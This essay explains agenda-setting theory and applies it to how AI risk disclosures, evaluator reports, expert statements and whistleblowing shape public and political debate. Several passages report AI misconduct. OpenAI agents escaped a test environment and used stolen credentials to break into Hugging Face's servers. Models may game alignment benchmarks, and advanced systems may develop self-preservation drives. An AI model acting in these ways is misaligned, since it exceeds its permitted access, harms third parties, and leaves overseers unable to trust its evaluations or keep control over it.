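# How public awareness of AI risks shapes the political agenda and democratic debate

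## What it means for an issue to reach the political agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, get attention from the media, the public and government. Governments can act only on problems that officials have heard of and chosen to spend time on. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their staff know far more than anyone else about what those systems can do and how they go wrong, but the companies' decisions affect everyone. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AI systems already inform decisions that affect billions of people every day, and the institutions that might check the systems have developed more slowly than the technology.

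Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled method for measuring the danger of losing control. Cotra works at METR, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests frontier models and investigates incidents.

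Outsiders mostly cannot assess AI risks for themselves. Cotra describes a "massive information asymmetry" that makes it hard for scientists outside the companies to contribute usefully to discussions of safety standards. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall go further, arguing that the firms often control the production and sharing of information about risk and may have reasons to hide or distort it. They draw on the histories of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, which are better evidence of a motive than of what AI companies have done. But some of the companies' own staff share this suspicion. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included transparency about how they assess risks. Computer Weekly reported that current and former employees of frontier companies afterwards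 published an open call for better protection of whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger), arguing that nobody could rely on their employers to share such information voluntarily.

What non-specialists learn about an AI system depends heavily on technical disclosure. This means making public what specialists know or believe about the system, such as test results, an incident, or their own estimate of the danger.

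### Three agendas with little room on them

The media agenda is the set of problems that get news coverage, the public agenda is the set that citizens call important, and the policy agenda is the set that officials are seriously working on. An issue can rank high on one agenda and be missing from another.

Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, similarly separated the general set of controversies that people accept as a legitimate public concern from the concrete items on a particular body's agenda, such as a legislative calendar or a court's docket. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* uses the example of Medicare for All, a proposal for government-run health insurance in the United States. Americans have argued about it for years, but on a strict reading such a proposal reaches the institutional agenda only when someone writes it into a bill and the bill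 goes to a committee. Cobb and Elder use the term "agenda building" for the struggle to get an issue that far.

Cobb and Elder expected formal agendas always to lag behind the wider controversy, and to lag most during upheavals such as technological change. This is partly because legislators have limited time and old business takes up much of it. Medical care, for example, kept returning to the US Congress throughout the 1950s and early 1960s until a law passed. Officials also choose what comes before them, and they listen more readily to groups that have money, economic importance or public respect. AI companies have the first two, while independent scientists rely mostly on public respect. Support from respected groups can help a cause. According to Cobb and Elder, the American antiwar movement began among students and won little public support until business groups, clergy, senators and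 military leaders joined it.

This reflected a worry that citizens in a democracy may have equal votes but very unequal influence over what they vote on. Cobb and Elder quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who guessed that the magazine publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than Dahl did over the alternatives that came up at a national election.

The political agenda has limited room because public attention is, as *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) argues, a scarce resource for which problems compete. Each arena of public debate has a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem that gets in needs continuing drama to stay there. Success in one arena makes success in others more likely, which helps to explain how an issue can grow quickly once it has started. In Geels and Penna's (2015) summary, a few problems achieve celebrity,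 professionals and activists sustain a larger number, and most stay on the margins.

Some figures for the shortage come from Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. An American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements and had room for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of the New York Times carried seven or eight. When researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average respondent managed four or five at most. Cable channels and newsletters had increased the volume of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues in it. (The internet has since multiplied the volume many times over. The day still has 24 hours.)

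Zhu also wrote the competition down as an equation. Let *P* be the share of people who name a given issue as the country's most important problem and *Q* the share who name a rival issue; let *M* be the news coverage of the given issue and *N* the coverage of the rival. With a single rival, the change in *P* from one period to the next is

$$\Delta P_t = b\,M_{t-1}Q_{t-1} - c\,N_{t-1}P_{t-1}$$

where *b* and *c* measure how strongly people respond to coverage. The term with *b* is recruitment: coverage of the issue wins over people who had been preoccupied with the rival. The term with *c* is defection, as coverage of the rival draws them away. For anyone trying to publicise a danger the implication is awkward. Their issue can lose ground while its own coverage holds steady, simply because something else has happened.

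Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991, covering the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. Some issues competed with each other for public attention, while in other cases one issue drew attention from another but not the reverse. A preliminary test suggested that studies of one issue at a time had overestimated the effect of coverage by 30 to 78 percent. Eleven months that included a war are a weak basis for a general law, and the exact percentages probably do not apply elsewhere, but the warning against studying issues in isolation seems sound.

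### How a wider audience changes the outcome

Publicity also changes who takes part in a dispute. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, illustrated this with a fight between Tom and Dick. Once Harry joins, it is a different fight, no matter what he does. Whoever is winning in private has good reason to keep Harry out, and the most effective way is to keep the conflict out of public view. The losers have reason to bring him in, and they do so by appealing to public authority, which Schattschneider called "socializing" the conflict.

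A safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may lose the argument with management. The balance of power inside the company will stay the same, but customers, investors, rival companies and legislators may all join the dispute if the researcher talks to a newspaper. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported fears of this kind, drawing on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

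The researcher may still lose, because Harry may want the new model sooner or may be busy with something else. Schattschneider considered the second the greater hazard. He thought a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws the public away usually threatens a cause more than a direct attack by its opponents, so the outcome depends on people's priorities as well as on what they want. He offered all this as a way of looking at politics and said outright that such a view cannot be proved. Zhu's equation is one attempt to make the part about competing issues testable. How much a wider audience shifts the result in a particular dispute remains a matter of judgement.

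An issue can reach the formal agenda without first winning public support. In *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process*, Cobb, Ross and Ross (1976) distinguished three routes. Groups with little access to decision makers must build a public following before they can hope to reach the formal agenda. Other issues start inside government, and its leaders then look for public support. In the third route, groups avoid the public as far as possible and rely on direct pressure. AI insiders do not all have the same options, since some can get a meeting with a minister and others would risk their jobs by writing to one. The head of a frontier company can choose between a private briefing and a public warning, while a junior researcher may have only the public route.

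### Problems, proposals and politics

Even a great deal of attention does not produce a law by itself. The best-known account of what else is needed is John Kingdon's 1984 book on the American federal government, which has more than 30,000 citations according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals, often long before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and who holds office.

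The streams run largely independently of one another, but they meet during a policy window, a short period when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is available, and the politics favour action. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time, energy and money on attaching a solution they favour to whatever problem has come up. They have to be quick because attention may shift to another subject before anyone has finished drafting, so a proposal that does not exist when the window opens will probably arrive too late.

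In September 2026, AI risk was widely recognized as a problem, but there was no agreed technical standard that a legislature could have required companies to meet. After a wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and a number of researchers and industry leaders argued for slowing AI development more generally. Yet Cotra, writing late that month, thought that even the prerequisites for a conversation about safety standards were missing, because there was no shared understanding of the current risk or of how well the companies' precautions worked.

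Kingdon's vocabulary is easy to borrow, which is also its weakness. DeLeo and his co-authors cite a review of more than 300 articles from 2000 to 2013, which found that scholars used the same words without sharing definitions. With terms this loose, an observer can nearly always find an open window once a law has passed, but predicting the next one is much harder. The scheme is most useful as a checklist, since anyone who uses it to argue that a warning will change the law must ask what the law would contain and who would vote for it.

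### From disclosure to legislation, and back

Together, these accounts suggest a sequence in which someone discloses a danger, journalists report it, and people who follow the news form an opinion about it. If enough of them come to rank the issue above others, legislators may take it up and pass a law. The process can fail at any step. Editors may pass over a technical report, readers may not believe it, or they may believe it but still vote on other issues. Reaching the policy agenda doesn't guarantee adoption either. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate stage, at which officials choose one of several competing ideas and make it public policy.

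At the start of the chain, much depends on whether someone is disclosing evidence or a belief. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on real-world threats it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) preferred such cases, because they are specific, to the general claim that AI will kill us all. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on what AI companies should disclose and is a client of Allison-Hope.) The employees' fears in Mills's report are beliefs. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model, so they have to assess the employees by what they have seen and what they stand to gain. The public has no way to check such a belief, but it can still be valuable, because someone who has worked with the model may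 notice a danger well before anybody can demonstrate it.

In practice the two overlap. A company chooses which cases go into its report. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough for readers to form their own views. But she acknowledges that when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it described its methods but did not publish the prompts or the code.

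Concern is easily confused with salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, while salience is how important they consider it compared with other issues. A voter can truthfully tell a pollster that AI frightens her and then vote based on the cost of housing. One explanation, which Zhu takes from Hilgartner and Bosk, is that people deal first with problems that affect them directly and have limited "surplus compassion" for the rest. If that is right, a threat to someone's job should gain salience more easily than a threat to the human species, even for someone who thinks extinction is far worse. Framing an issue around one aspect, such as jobs, children or extinction, may then affect how high people rank it as well as how they understand it.

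Research on the media has mostly followed influence from the press to the public, as McCombs and Shaw did in their landmark 1972 study. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, object that this leaves out how governments affect the media and public agendas. Politicians make news, and Congress starts many of the controversies that it later appears to be responding to. Policy also moves opinion. When government becomes more liberal, the public tends to become more conservative, and vice versa. Kingdon had given the media a small part because the insiders he interviewed did, but Wolfe and her co-authors think the media often amplify some signals for both officials and citizens. Their example is American crime policy in the mid-1980s. Rising crime brought more coverage and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which made more news. The cycle continued even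 after the crime rate had stopped rising.

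## What AI experts disclose and why it is or is not believed

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies supply most of the public information about the risks of their models, and that President Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves. The public also hears from outside evaluators, experts who sign joint statements, and people who resign. In each case, it matters who decides what to disclose and how much of it others can check.

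When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that gives the model's results on tests of capability and safety. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to print. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests once the model is on sale, but not on versions that the company keeps for its own staff. Scores can mislead even when a company reports them honestly. For example, alignment benchmarks test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

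An AI company may still have some control over results published under an outside evaluator's name. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can at least take it into account.

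Companies also decide, within legal limits, which incidents to report. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hugging Face could examine its own servers, so OpenAI was not the only possible source of information about the incident. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own network and harms nobody else, outsiders will probably learn only what the company tells them.

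### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Outside evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and the most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

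Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

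Readers have to take much of the rest on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's findings did depend on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster.

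The redactions matter more because the released models are not enough to establish whether the pace of AI progress has lastingly changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but outsiders cannot test them.

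The access had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism even if it takes no money. Even so, METR (2026) found in May 2026 that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

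The August risk report is a more telling case, because METR had access to the private version and could compare it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing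 for its stock-market flotation that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the change.

### Why some details should stay unpublished

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The first reason is hard to dispute. A working method for getting round a model's safeguards, the steps by which a model helped someone with a dangerous pathogen, or an unfixed software flaw would be as useful to an attacker as to a regulator. Security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the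 software's maker about a flaw first and publishing after it is fixed. A company can usually announce that a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, and describe who tested it and how, without publishing details that an attacker could use.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information, and in the METR case the company's interest is hard to separate from the public's. Anyone who thinks the race between AI companies is dangerous has grounds for not publishing details that would help every competitor move faster. Withholding those details also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers cannot tell whether a particular paragraph was removed to avoid speeding up the race or to protect that lead.

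Anthropic addresses this by showing sensitive material to evaluators with the necessary expertise and no equity in the company, and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. This is better than silence, but the public still cannot see the evidence behind those conclusions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the full evidence without revealing it to competitors.

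### Joint statements and resignations

A joint statement can disclose what experts believe without explaining why they believe it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's brevity helped attract signatures, because people who disagreed about much else could accept it. But it also meant that the statement gave no probability, no account of how extinction might happen and no proposal, so outsiders could check little beyond who had signed.

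Signers of later statements asked for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, by The Next Web, listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision in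 February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anyone can check what the company promised and withdrew, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether it is "safe".

An expert who resigns can decide alone what to say, within any confidentiality terms that still apply. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned a year later. He wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The second complaint was more useful to outsiders because OpenAI had publicly promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, so journalists could ask whether the team had received it.

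### What makes a warning credible

Most listeners cannot judge the technical content of any of this, so they have to judge the speaker. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. Write *D* for "the danger is real" and *W* for "this person warns of it". Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

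The last fraction is the odds a listener gave to the danger before hearing the warning, and the fraction before it measures how much the warning should change those odds. If the speaker would have warned whether or not the danger was real, because warnings bring attention or funding, that fraction is close to 1 and the listener's odds should hardly change.

An expert's warning is more likely to be sincere if giving it means losing money, because few people would accept that loss to spread an alarm they don't believe. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people have given up more than money for mistaken beliefs, and those who choose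 to work on AI safety tend to be worried before they start.

Statements against the speaker's interest gain credibility in a similar way. American courts sometimes admit hearsay on this ground, reasoning that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe what they are saying. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers is such a statement, although it would be less convincing if Hugging Face was about to announce the same thing. Claims that can be checked are also more credible, even to people who never check them, because a rival or a journalist can easily expose a false claim about a specific date or promise.

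Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If three experts each give an independent warning that is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds of danger rise eightfold. If all three are repeating the conclusion of one unpublished test, the odds only double. A list of a thousand names shows that an opinion is not eccentric, but it may contain much less evidence than its length suggests, particularly when the signers have read the same essays and talked to one another.

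### How far the experts agree

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, who thinks it is effectively zero. To find out why experts differ, Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (10 percent) replied.

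Of the experts surveyed, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An expert who says catastrophic risks deserve concern may therefore not endorse a particular warning about them.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Safety researchers agreed least that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

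Field also found that the least worried were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better communication should begin with the concepts. That may be right, but the causation could equally run the other way, because people who find the whole subject implausible may not bother to read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning. The sample included only about ten of them, mostly recruited through Field's fellowship. The survey is therefore better evidence that two camps exist than of how large each one is. The 42 percent who thought human-level AI too distant to worry about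 might also well answer differently now.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers over several rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, designing weapons or hacking, came highest at 21.5 percent, while competitive races between developers or states came to 16.6 percent. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even if people took practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

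These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" here covers a wide range of harms: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina met the financial threshold in 2005. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that the different thresholds may not be equivalent. The experts' final answers are also not independent, because the method lets them learn from each other.

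A scientist who warns that AI could plausibly do enormous damage within a few years can fairly say that other experts agree, but not that experts expect extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Many people would find that risk intolerable for any technology, but it does not mean the participants expected extinction to happen.

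### What discourages insiders from speaking

The public also hears only some of the warnings that AI company employees could give, because speaking out can be expensive. The companies have legitimate secrets, and the confidentiality agreements their staff sign make no exception for worrying facts. Employees may also hold much of their wealth in company shares, which lose value if a warning succeeds. In May 2024 Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and threatened those who refused with the loss of equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released former staff from the promise.

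The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open call for whistleblower protection that followed the Seoul summit. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mainly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them was not yet illegal.

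Two years later, the boundary between confidentiality and safety work was still in dispute. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three published an open letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

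Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs, according to ABC News. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that "talking to METR" was part of his work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

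OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no further detail. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing work they had good reason to think the company wanted. The researchers also feared that the affair had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That concern does not depend on which account is right, because an employee deciding how frank to be with an evaluator sees only that three people who dealt with outsiders lost their jobs.

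### Whistleblower protection

California has the most specific American law on disclosures by AI employees. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

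The act protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act of December 2025, has no whistleblower section. Employees there rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and independent contractors. For some AI workers, this protection is broader than that of California's AI-specific law, but neither law gives much help to people who go to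 the press.

The European Union goes further on that point. Since August 2, 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and shareholders as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so the directive offers less protection to a researcher who believes that a fully compliant model is dangerous.

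In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not anyone has broken a law, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

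### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to attract investors. Some also suspect that established companies want rules that only they can afford to obey. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research group, argued in 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering.

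Critics charge that executives would warn about AI whether or not the danger were real. This charge has some merit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that the company's progress had doubled in speed, a finding that could please investors as well as frighten regulators. An executive's general statement that AI is terrifyingly capable therefore deserves little weight by itself.

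The charge of salesmanship fits other speakers badly. Hinton left his post at Google before he began to speak freely, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his wealth. The experts in the Delphi study gave their ratings anonymously, so no individual could win publicity with a frightening number. The charge also doesn't fit everything the companies do. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that its figure of 1.97 was below two, when it could have boasted by rounding up. This looks more like reluctance to admit to having reached a worrying level than like salesmanship, but it is also a failure of candour, because it plays the figure down.

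The evidence on whether AI companies warn of risks to win favourable rules is mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023, and the next year his company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A company that simply wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors might have welcomed the bill. But a company seeking favourable treatment would also oppose strict rules and support mild ones, so its lobbying has to be judged bill by bill.

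A self-interested warning can also be true. People who sell smoke alarms have a motive to warn about fires, but the danger is still real. The signers of the November 2026 statement accused Anthropic of racing to build what it warned about, and a reader can accept both that accusation and the company's warning.

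## How a disclosure becomes news

Most people will never read a system card or an evaluator's report. If they hear about a disclosure, it is through journalists or shared posts. Researchers who study agenda-setting test whether the issues that get the most coverage are also the ones the public calls important. For the same place and period, they count the stories on each issue, often separating prominent stories from minor ones, and ask a sample of people to name the most important problems. Then they calculate how closely the two lists of issues agree.

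### Measuring the influence of the news

The method goes back to McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They chose these voters because campaign news was most likely to affect them. Interviewers asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts, which supplied almost all of the town's political news. The main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between voters' emphasis on the issues and that of major news stories was +.967, where 1 would be a perfect match, and for minor stories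 it was +.979.

Many later researchers have compared the order of the issues, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of issues and *d* is the difference between an issue's rank in the news and its rank among the public. Take five issues with invented ranks:

| Issue | Rank in the news | Rank among the public | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
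| Economy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Immigration | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Health care | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Crime | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or .7. That looks like strong agreement, yet AI is second in the news and only fourth among the public. A high overall correlation says little about any single issue. It is also easy to get by luck with so few issues, since 14 of the 120 possible orderings would match the news at least this well. (McCombs and Shaw's own figures can't be rank correlations of five untied issues, because those move in steps of .1. They presumably correlated the amounts of coverage and the numbers of mentions.)

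The match also doesn't show who influenced whom. Editors may have led the voters, or they may have printed what they knew readers cared about. Both may have been reacting to the same events, since people in 1968 had reason to worry about Vietnam without a newspaper's prompting. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove the media influenced voters, but they thought this was the most likely explanation, because few voters see national politics first-hand and because none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill, so they had little reason to tailor their coverage to its residents. The first reason applies well to frontier AI. People notice rising prices without the press, but almost nobody outside the companies has seen an unreleased model.

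An experiment can settle the direction of influence, but newspapers don't normally let researchers decide when they publish. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years recruiting 48 mostly small American outlets. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for the articles and used the other as the control. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, counting posts on Twitter (now X) about the whole policy area.

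Posts rose by 19.4 percent on the first day. Over the week the articles produced about 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7 percent of an ordinary day's volume, or roughly a tenth of the week's. The increase came partly from more people joining in, and the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. Opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. The effect on volume had disappeared by the sixth day.

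This is a large effect for about three small outlets. But the design excluded breaking news and favoured quiet weeks, so a sensational resignation may have an effect of quite a different size. AI was not among the eleven areas studied. King and his co-authors also measured what people posted, which is different from what they consider important. Someone who posts angrily about water quality may not think of it when a pollster calls.

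### Which disclosures get picked up

McCombs and Shaw estimated that a newspaper used about 15 percent of the material available to it on a given day. In a 1965 article on foreign news, Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed that events are more likely to be selected if they are negative, if they centre on an identifiable person, and if their meaning is unambiguous. An insider's resignation fits all three criteria well, unlike a technical report with wide error bars.

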